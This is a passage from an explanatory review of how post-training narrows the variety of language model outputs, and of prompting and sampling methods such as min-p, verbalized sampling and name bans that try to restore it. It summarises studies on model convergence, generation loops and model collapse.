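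A tuned model can evidently retell much the same story in many different words. The base model's wording score may also have been low because base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. Its score rose from 0.23 at the study's temperature of 0.6 to 0.36 at 1.0. SFT probably fixed some of that repetition.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a separate model to check whether sentences from different outputs contradicted one another. By this measure, the Think line's stories were almost as varied as the base model's (1.12 versus 1.16, where values above 1 mean contradictions outweigh agreement). The stories evidently still differed in their details, even though their overall content had become more alike.

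### Turning off the reasoning

The Think models reason before they answer, and this reasoning could itself make their answers more similar. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered directly. If the written reasoning caused the narrowing, variety should have returned.

On most tasks, suppressing the model's reasoning hardly increased the variety of its outputs. For stories, embedding distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, far below the base model's 0.54, and for school math problems it stayed at 0.05. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning doesn't recover variety on any task.

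Their figures for summaries don't fit that conclusion. For Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For CNN/DailyMail articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. But the summaries also got worse. The share of the model's news summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98 percent to 50 percent, so some of the regained variety may come from worse summaries. The model had also never trained on empty reasoning sections, so the test may have disrupted more than the reasoning.

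### Is lost variety always a loss?

Some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers. On tasks where software can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues tested whether tuning removed wrong answers or also made the right ones more alike. They measured embedding distance among all 16 outputs, then among only the correct ones. If tuning only removes mistakes, the first distance falls and the second stays the same.

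The share of lost variety that they attribute to narrowing among correct answers depends on the task. It is 83.4 percent on IFEval, which tests instructions such as a required length or format, between 57 and 64 percent on the math tests, and 38 percent on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Dividing the drops in their published averages gives higher figures for the final Think model, about 95 percent for IFEval and 65 percent for MBPP. The split evidently depends on the method of calculation, but IFEval's share is much higher than MBPP's either way. IFEval is also closer than MBPP to a request for a joke or a story, since countless different texts can meet a length limit.

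When training narrows the range of a model's correct answers, users gain less from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On one algebra test, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both got about 49 percent right on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

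Stories have no answer key, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini compare them. The final Think and Instruct models each won just over 97 percent of comparisons with the base model, while RL-Zero models, which had kept nearly all their variety, won only about half. Tuning seems to have improved the stories a great deal, but a judge that sees one story from each model can't detect that the tuned model has written much the same story 15 other times.

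Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine quality and variety in a single measure. They asked versions of Llama and Tülu for programs on 108 open-ended tasks, 32 times per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. One version of their measure is

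effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of all programs

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 6 are valid and all 6 are different. A tuned model writes 28 valid programs, but only 14 different ones. The base model scores 6/32, or 0.19, and the tuned model 14/32, or 0.44, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates. (The numbers are invented.)

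In the real results, preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models, which scored higher than base models. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but tuning increased the number of valid programs enough to make up for the repetition.

Preference-tuned models also did better on 100 story prompts, but there the score for each pair of stories is

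quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

with an AI judge supplying the ratings. If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while dissimilarity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 (again invented numbers), the score rises from 0.13 to 0.32 although the stories have become more alike. The measure suits someone who wants as many good and different drafts as possible from a fixed number of tries. A reader who is tired of heroes called Elias cares more about the similarity term, and before the adjustment for quality, tuned models' stories were less varied.

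### Calibration over the valid answers

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, look for the bottleneck in the probabilities a model assigns as it writes. They define validity as the total probability of all acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers divided by how many there are:

diversity = exp(H) / |V|

where V is the set of acceptable answers and H is the entropy of the model's choices among them. If there are four acceptable answers and the model chooses them 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the time, its diversity is 0.64.

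The researchers identify two faults, both found across 14 models. The first is poor "order calibration": some acceptable tokens rank below unacceptable ones, so a rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens has to exclude good options or let in bad ones. To estimate how much diversity this loses, the researchers restricted the first two tokens to those that another model judged could lead to acceptable text. Average embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff rule and 0.25 with no cutoff, though the results varied a lot between prompts.

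The second fault is poor "shape calibration", in which a few acceptable tokens have nearly all the probability. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, it ranked the acceptable tokens above all the others but didn't choose evenly among them. Raising the temperature makes the rarely chosen states more likely, but it also makes the thousands of tokens that don't lead to any state more likely.

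The researchers prove that this conflict gets worse as the text gets longer, assuming that probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next on the ranked list. A temperature low enough to exclude nearly all unacceptable tokens then leaves the model with effectively one choice. At a step with at least two acceptable tokens, this cuts diversity by half or more, so after ten such steps at most about a thousandth remains. Real distributions are less regular, but the argument helps explain why davinci's tuned relative went straight from stock answers to incoherent text as Janus raised the temperature.

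Poor calibration describes how a narrowed model behaves, so it is compatible with the explanations based on training. Either imitating narrow examples or preference tuning with a small β could produce sharp peaks in the model's probabilities. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not establish which training stage is responsible.

### What this means for the preference explanation

The Think line lost 62 percent of its variety before it was trained on any preference comparisons, so typicality bias in its own preference data can't have caused that loss. Such bias also can't explain the drop in surprise that Nik Khah and Bahreini found after SFT. DPO removed only 4 percent of the Think line's variety, but little was left to remove, so the small loss doesn't show that preference tuning is harmless. The Instruct line entered DPO with more variety and lost 23 percent at that stage.

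The bias could still have come from the teachers. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models had all gone through post-training, and a student that imitates a teacher with less varied output becomes less varied too. Something similar may have happened with text-davinci-002. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure the teachers' variety before and after their tuning, so inheritance remains a plausible guess.

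The study by Kirk and colleagues is consistent with this. Their SFT examples were summaries by many Reddit users, which presumably left the model with plenty of variety, and RLHF then removed a good deal of it. A clean test would use SFT to train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with answers from many people and the other with answers from a tuned model, then apply identical preference tuning to both. None of these studies did that.

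The RL-Zero results are also consistent with the theory, since software checks many of the answers in this kind of training and correct answers often get the same reward. But most RL-Zero models also improved much less than the others. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the school math problems on the first try, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final Think model. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little.

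### When narrowing turns into an override

All these studies measure what a model does when a prompt leaves room for choice. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether the same training also makes a default harder to override. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favoring the individual and one favoring the group. They trained models to prefer one side, then instructed them to answer from the other.

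At first, the models were good at taking either side when told to. With SFT, the trained side became the default on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when told to take the opposite side. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, which were stronger with a weaker KL penalty. When the models answered in their own words, they could still argue for the other side later into training, but eventually this ability declined too.

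In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. In only a small share did it recognize the right answer and still choose the other. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the model's ability to follow instructions but left the default mostly intact. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, while commercial models learn from a far more varied mix. Still, it shows that any of the three methods can first create a default and then turn it into an override.

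## Convergence across models and in automated loops

Language models from different companies often give similar answers to the same open-ended query. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 queries from a collection of 26,000 open-ended queries from real users. Their main comparisons cover 25 of the models, with 50 answers from each model to each query.

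Answers from a single model were usually very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of the sets. To compare models, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to a query, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. On average, about eight models had. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model. In the best-known example, which asked for a metaphor about time, they report just two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

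### How similar is too similar?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) rechecked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with data that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90 percent mentioned a river, 4.5 percent a thief and 3.3 percent weaving. The answers have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters. When they tried 12 topics on newer models, the answers about time were also among the least varied.

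Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same query with answers to different queries, which have almost nothing in common. Two answers to one query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same query that used different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

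| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| same query, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| same query, same model | – | 61% |

(The last row comes from the original study, with a sampling method meant to increase variety.) A similarity above 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea, but the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Both answers in each original pair came from the same model, so the excess is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers.

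The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the count would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 independent human writers.

### Models compared with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provided a human baseline. The study gave 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

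The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which may explain part of the gap. The researchers checked the effect of length only for answers from the same model, where it made little difference.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, which avoided both embeddings and differences in length. The study put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named, and "serendipity" made up 46 percent of the answers to "Pick a word".

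For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed as many examples as they could. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students' first answers. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66 percent of the students named the United States and the models did so twice in 820 answers. The students' answers date from around 2004, and a broader group of people would probably give more varied answers.

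For requests like these, consulting several models adds little variety. If three models each have a 95 percent chance of answering "oak", all three will give that answer 86 percent of the time. Three people who each have a 31 percent chance, the rate among the students, will all give it 3 percent of the time. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to agree on the replacement. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of their answers were mustard.

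It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between responses from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The study embedded each list of uses as a whole and didn't control for length or layout, so some of the larger drop may come from more uniform formatting. Parikh found no overall trend among models of the same tier. Several product lines became more conventional, but some of the newest Claude models were less conventional than their predecessors.

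### Why different models agree

Jiang and colleagues mention pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possible causes, but didn't test any of them. The most plausible explanations seem to be that companies train on much of the same web text, on the outputs of one another's models, and on similar preference data.

If shared web text is the cause, word frequency alone doesn't explain the effect. Parikh found that the models' favorite answer was the one most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot," yet carrot made up 92 percent of the vegetables. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favorites would have averaged 12 percent of the answers instead of 63 percent. Fortier and colleagues likewise found that frequency in pretraining data alone didn't predict which metaphors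 a model would favor. Neither result rules out a more specific influence, such as how often "oak" appears as an example of a tree.

Base models already lean toward the shared answers. Parikh took about six common answers per category and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. This matched the most common answer among the 105 models in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. SFT then made the shared answers much more frequent. In OLMo 3.1 32B, their share rose from 23 to 54 percent, and later training stages changed it little.

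The base version of the same model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but the SFT version gave it 14 percent of the time. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those, a simulated tool that picks random words returns it more often than any other word. The models that wrote the examples may have passed on their own habit, much as student models imitate their teachers' narrow range, but the evidence is only suggestive. A smaller OLMo model never gave the word at any stage of training.

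Post-training can also make models diverge. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, yet their most frequent answers differ in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Shared pretraining therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on preference data is indirect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers of similar quality. If different companies' reward models arbitrarily favored the same answers among equally good ones, preference tuning could push their language models toward those answers. But correlations usually fall when researchers keep only items with similar ratings. The comparison also doesn't show that the companies' reward models share such preferences.

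*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study, offers a similar list of causes for agreement in forecasting. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini's predictions on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome and all three models are scored against the same outcomes. For example, three forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

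### Drawing and describing, 100 times over

Models can also arrive at shared defaults when one works on another's output. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this cycle 100 times. The researchers tested 100 deliberately varied starting prompts, each with LLaVA's temperature set to seven values between 0.1 and 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

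One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying documents on a fragile peace deal. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library itself, and finally a luxurious red room. Across runs, the descriptions generally moved far from the starting prompts. After about 20 cycles, the changes between steps leveled off in size but remained larger at higher temperatures.

The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses, city streets at night, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music" because they are polished but generic.

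To see whether other models behaved the same way, the researchers combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting prompts. All the pairs ended in clusters of similar pictures, with slight differences between pairs. The captioning model explained 13.6 percent of the variance in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, the image generator 0.2 percent, and the interaction between the two 0.8 percent, leaving about 85 percent unexplained. These figures concern the amount of change, so they don't show which model determines whether a run ends at a lighthouse or a cathedral.

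### Are the end points stock photographs?

Hintze and colleagues suggest that the loop converges on pictures that are overrepresented in training data, such as stock photographs and tourist images. They call these end points attractors, meaning states that a process tends to move toward and then stay near. The motifs look like stock photographs, but the researchers didn't examine the training data, leaving that question to future work.

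The count of 12 groups is also imprecise. K-means, the clustering method the researchers used, divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests. They chose the number with the elbow method, which tries more and more groups and looks for the point where adding another barely improves the fit. This gave between 14 and 20 groups for the individual temperatures but only 12 for all 700 runs together. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the same motifs recur at every temperature. But a combined set can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts, so the drop mainly shows how rough the method is. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery".

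The style may come partly from the instructions. Hintze and colleagues prompted LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which could easily add dramatic light and grandeur at every step, and they didn't report a comparison with plain descriptions. Lighthouses also appear often in stories written by language models, so this motif could come from the language side of the loop as much as from photographs. All the models are several generations older than the leading ones of 2026, which may follow prompts more closely and describe pictures more accurately.

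A loop can become stable without erasing all trace of where it began. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures in a similar loop were already much alike from the second round. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a loop that turned horses into zebras and back 200 times, with no randomness. The pictures settled into textures and stripes that depended on the starting image.

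### Chains of human retelling

Stories drift in a similar way when people retell them from memory. In experiments the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, each person retold the previous person's version. According to Hintze and colleagues, the stories became simpler, some details became more prominent, and the content came to fit what the tellers expected. In later experiments, people learned a mathematical relationship from examples and then produced the examples for the next person. Whatever the original relationship, the examples tended toward a rising straight line as they passed from person to person.

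A simple model explains why. Suppose each learner sees data d, uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each hypothesis h, and picks one in proportion to those probabilities. If the hypotheses in circulation already follow the learners' prior p(h), the next learner's hypotheses will follow

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior thus reproduces itself, and under fairly general conditions a chain approaches it from any starting point. What the first person learned eventually stops mattering.

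A loop of image and language models may not end up at the frequencies in its training data, because the two models can have different priors and classifier-free guidance exaggerates some features. But a small bias at each step can still add up to a strong default. As an invented example, suppose each cycle has a 5 percent chance of turning a library into a palace and a 1 percent chance of turning a palace into a library. A run that starts from a library has a 38 percent chance of showing a palace after 10 cycles and an 83 percent chance after 100. Someone who runs a single cycle would see the change only one time in 20, so a loop's end points can greatly overstate the default in ordinary use.

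Text-only chains also drift. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts along a chain and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The attractors, meaning the values toward which these properties drifted, depended on the model, the instructions and the starting text, and were stronger for toxicity than for length.

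Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which people communicated through drawings. Interaction helped preserve variety, while one-way transmission made the drawings simpler. The loop in Hintze and colleagues' own study had no person to reject a dull picture or point out that the prime minister had disappeared.

### When models train on generated data

Model collapse involves a different loop, in which the models themselves change. Shumailov and colleagues described it in a 2024 *Nature* paper. The models lose rare content and eventually produce uniform and often meaningless results, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025).

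*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate over generations of models. A finite sample misses some rare content, a model may be unable to represent the full distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. The first error alone can cause lasting losses. Suppose one in a million pictures shows a watch at 2:35, and a developer trains the next model only on a million pictures from the current one. Even if the current model reproduces the frequencies perfectly, the new training set has a 37 percent chance of containing no such picture.

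Shumailov and colleagues' result applies most directly when generated data replaces real data. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that later work broke this cycle by adding generated data to the real data instead. In the watch example, every new model would still have access to the original pictures of watches at 2:35. The amount of real data needed depends on the setup. In one experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), only 10 percent of each round's data was fresh, and the outputs still drifted away from the original distribution. Researchers also disagree about how long the protection lasts. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and another study in which collapse persisted even with a mixture of real and generated data.

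The models in Hintze and colleagues' loop had fixed weights, so they would process a new prompt the same way after 100 cycles as before the first. The chain of pictures lost variety, but starting over with a new prompt would undo that. Retraining, however, can remove rare content from the model itself, and a new prompt will not bring it back.

### People who write with models

Whether shared defaults narrow human work depends on how people use model output. Doshi and Hauser tested this with short stories in 2024. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, evaluators considered stories by writers with access to AI ideas more creative and better written than stories by writers working alone. The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

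The two findings are compatible. Suppose ten writers each have a different idea of middling quality, and a model offers them better ideas, but only three in total. Each writer may gain by accepting one, but the ten stories then contain only three ideas between them, a loss that no single writer would notice. Parikh cites a brainstorming experiment in which a language model made people's ideas more alike without their noticing.

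According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Padmakumar and He found in 2024 that when people wrote with a model tuned to follow instructions, their texts became less varied in content. Parikh, summarizing the study, attributes the effect specifically to the tuned model, which suggests that the narrowing of a model's output after pretraining can carry over into what people write.

All of these experiments concern text and ideas, so they do not show whether designers who use image generators also produce more similar pictures. Designers might avoid the effect by generating dozens of images and rejecting the generic ones, but accepting the first attractive result would pass on the model's default.

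## Prompting and sampling methods that move models off their defaults

Someone who can't retrain a model can still reword the prompt or change the sampling method, which is how the software picks tokens or removes noise.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Raising the temperature is the simplest change, but it helps little when one answer has nearly all the probability. Suppose a language model has reached the token that decides which joke it will tell. The stock joke has a probability of 99 percent, nine other good jokes have 0.1 percent each, and 10,000 tokens that lead to nonsense share the last 0.1 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

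| Temperature | Stock joke | Nine other jokes together | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% | 71% |

The nine good jokes have a combined probability of at most about 8 percent at any temperature. Each nonsense token remains very unlikely as the temperature rises, but there are so many of them that their combined probability increases more than that of the good jokes.

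Developers often combine temperature with a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p keeps every token that is at least p times as likely as the top one, so it discards more tokens when the top one is very likely and fewer when many are plausible.

In the joke example, min-p at 0.05 discards everything below about 5 percent, which removes the nonsense but also the nine good jokes. If the software applies a temperature of 3 before the cut-off, each good joke has about a tenth of the stock joke's probability and survives, while the nonsense tokens still fall below the cut-off. The stock joke ends up with 53 percent and the nine good jokes share the other 47 percent. In real models, however, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that some acceptable tokens rank below unacceptable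 ones, and no cut-off of this kind can separate them.

### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p sampling and reported that it improved both quality and diversity over the usual methods. The machine learning conference ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the original paper's data and concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim.

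Much of the dispute is about a study in which people rated texts from three samplers at three temperatures. The original paper left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total, and compared min-p only with top-p. It also pooled all the settings into a single test, including a top-p of 0.1, which keeps very few tokens and so put top-p at a disadvantage. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 separate comparisons in the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

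Min-p's developers responded with a new human study. Min-p scored higher than rival methods in some conditions, but only at higher temperatures, where its own scores were lower. It had no clear advantage at the lower temperatures that produced the best texts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested four samplers on school math problems with nine models and 31 temperatures. When the same number of settings was tried for each sampler, min-p performed about as well as the others. But math problems with a single right answer are a poor test of variety, and correcting for 12 tests makes small real differences hard to detect. Only one comparison remained significant after the correction: min-p against sampling with no cut-off, on quality at a temperature of 3. A cut-off should help most at that temperature, because so much of the probability has moved to nonsense. Min-p seems to make very high temperatures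 less harmful, but there is no good evidence that it gives better or more varied text than a well-chosen ordinary setting.

### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt but not the sampler. A user who wants a joke about coffee writes, "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." The model writes five jokes and gives a probability for each. The user can keep all five or have software draw one at random, weighted by those probabilities. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. They add up to 0.62, so the software has to rescale them to total 1, which gives the first joke a 29 percent chance of being drawn.

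To explain why this helps, Zhang and colleagues consider a model that has collapsed completely and always gives its single most likely response to a prompt. What that response looks like depends on the prompt:

- If the prompt asks for one joke, the most likely response is one particular joke, and the user gets it every time.
- If the prompt asks for k jokes, the most likely response is a particular list. Picking from the list at random gives each joke a probability of 1/k.
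- If the prompt asks for k jokes with probabilities, the most likely response is a list with numbers attached. Picking according to the numbers gives joke i its stated probability p_i.

In the last case, the results can match the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities do. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, the final probabilities are also off by at most ε. A plain list can't reproduce an uneven distribution because each item is equally likely to be picked.

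The proof makes the generous assumption that the list includes every possible answer, but a completely collapsed model asked for five jokes would list the same five every time. The probabilities in the list are also text that the model writes, not readings of its internal probabilities, but there is some evidence that they carry information. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name US states and compared the results with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.54 for single requests, 0.44 for a list and 0.14 for a list with probabilities.

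### How much variety it adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies. They compared 30 responses per prompt and measured the mean embedding distance, here multiplied by 100:

| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities | Same, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
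| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

The paper's main result is that verbalized sampling, which asks for five responses with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as single requests. A plain list without probabilities already produced about 60 percent of that gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90 percent for jokes. Human raters, who scored pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), saw a similar pattern in jokes, with averages of 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. But for stories, the list hardly raised the human ratings (from 2.74 to 2.76), while verbalized sampling raised them to 3.06.

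Quality fell slightly. An AI judge's average score for stories fell from 59.3 to 56.5, and the scores for poems and jokes fell by about one point. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. A user can increase diversity further by asking only for responses with a stated probability below some threshold, such as 0.01. Lower thresholds generally gave more varied results.

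The paper also reports that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, based on a single model family, Tülu 3 with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 22.5, and single requests to the version after DPO scored 5.3. Verbalized sampling scored about 15, which is two thirds of the base model's score but recovers only a little over half of the diversity that tuning had removed.

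### Is a plain list just as good?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that tells the model to list as many valid answers as it can. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set and divides by the highest possible total. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as countries in North America, the measure is the share of correct answers that the model found.

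| Model and questions | List everything | List everything, with probabilities | Original verbalized sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fixed answers (50 tries) | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, fixed answers (50 tries) | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Llama 8B, open questions (200 tries) | 26.1% | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, open questions (200 tries) | 24.8% | 19.6% | 17.5% |

Adding probabilities helped in only one of the four comparisons, and then by about one point. This doesn't contradict the gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times, which was over single requests, whereas Liu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with a list. When Zhang and colleagues also used a list, the advantage was only 6 to 20 percent. The findings still conflict on whether that smaller advantage is real, but the studies used different models, prompts and measures. Diversity coverage also doesn't account for how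 often each answer appears, so probabilities that match a realistic distribution can't raise the score. A list is probably enough for brainstorming, but probabilities are more useful for simulating a population in which some answers should be common and others rare.

Asking for a list of answers increases variety but can lower quality. Liu and colleagues picked one of 18 open models at random for each question and collected 50 answers. Lists gave about 28 different answers, compared with about 14 from single requests, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. On another set of questions, the answers in lists were about a third as long as single answers, and later items tended to be worse than earlier ones. A user who needs one excellent story may do better with a single request.

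Changing models can also increase diversity. On a set of real users' questions, the best single model reached a diversity coverage of 23.8 percent, while choosing the best model for each question would have reached 33.0 percent. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small program that predicts the best model from the question, and it reached 26.3 percent. Different models evidently do better on different questions, even though they often default to the same answers.

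### Can a prompt undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference, when a finished model generates output, can't by themselves make up for the variety that post-training removed. The results from verbalized sampling seem to contradict this, but Karouzos and colleagues based their conclusion on suppressing the model's written reasoning. They didn't ask the model for lists or distributions, so their experiment doesn't show that every other prompt would fail.

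A model's weights determine its probabilities for every prompt, but training can narrow the answers to some prompts more than others. If most requests in the training data ask for a single answer, asking for a distribution may draw out other answers that the weights still contain. *PRISM* (2026) cites Karouzos and colleagues only for the point that training data and learned weights, as well as the choice of sampler, can affect diversity. This is consistent with a prompt recovering some of the lost diversity. In the Tülu experiment, about a third of the base model's diversity was still missing, and no prompt can recover an answer that the weights no longer contain.

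### What replaces a banned name

When a user forbids a default, something has to take its place. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied this with character names. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five simple pictures or the words for them. They measured concentration as the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name. If name i occurs c_i times among N characters, this is

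Σ c_i (c_i − 1) / [N (N − 1)]

If three of ten characters are named Elara and the other seven names are all different, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is 6/90, or 6.7 percent. The average for ordinary stories was 7.3 percent, and a typical model gave its most common name to over a fifth of its characters. The popularity of names among real people doesn't explain this. Leo made up 16.6 percent of the characters in the French stories but only 0.7 percent of births in the French records.

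Simply telling a model to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Concentration rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance. More specific methods did better. In this table, old favorites are names that made up at least 2 percent of a model's characters in ordinary stories. The last column shows how many names in the English stories appear in US records of real first names.

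| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Due to old favorites | Due to other names | Real names in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary request | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| ban on the model's 20 most common names | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| reviewer that sends back overused names | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| verbalized sampling of names | 0.8% | – | – | 43% |
| verbalized sampling with strict tracking | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

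The ban reduced concentration by more than three quarters, but each model then had a new most common name. Hemlock replaced Tiber in stories by Gemma 3 27B, Veyra replaced Elias for Ministral 3 14B, and Zog replaced Elara for Qwen 3.6 35B. Many replacements were invented names, which is why the share of real names fell so sharply.

The ban raised Llama 3.3 70B's chance of a shared name from 2.8 to 8.1 percent. Without the ban, the model rarely named its characters. When it received a list of forbidden names, it began to name characters and used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

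Banning a model's favorite name can make its choices more concentrated. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model uses Elara for 60 percent of its characters, Lyra for 30 percent and ten other names for 1 percent each. If a ban on Elara leaves the relative probabilities of the other names unchanged, Lyra's share rises to 75 percent, and the chance that two characters share a name rises from 45 to 57 percent. Banning Lyra too would spread the choices evenly over the ten remaining names, but only because this example has no third favorite. Fixed lists in the sampler or in training, such as those used by Antislop, have the same weakness.

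### Keeping count across stories

The most effective method in the study, speculative naming, keeps a running count of names:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set.
3. Software gives every name a score, which is its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is higher.
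4. The software discards any set that contains a name with a score of 2 percent or more, then takes the remaining set with the highest stated probability. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest total score.
5. It inserts the names and updates the count.

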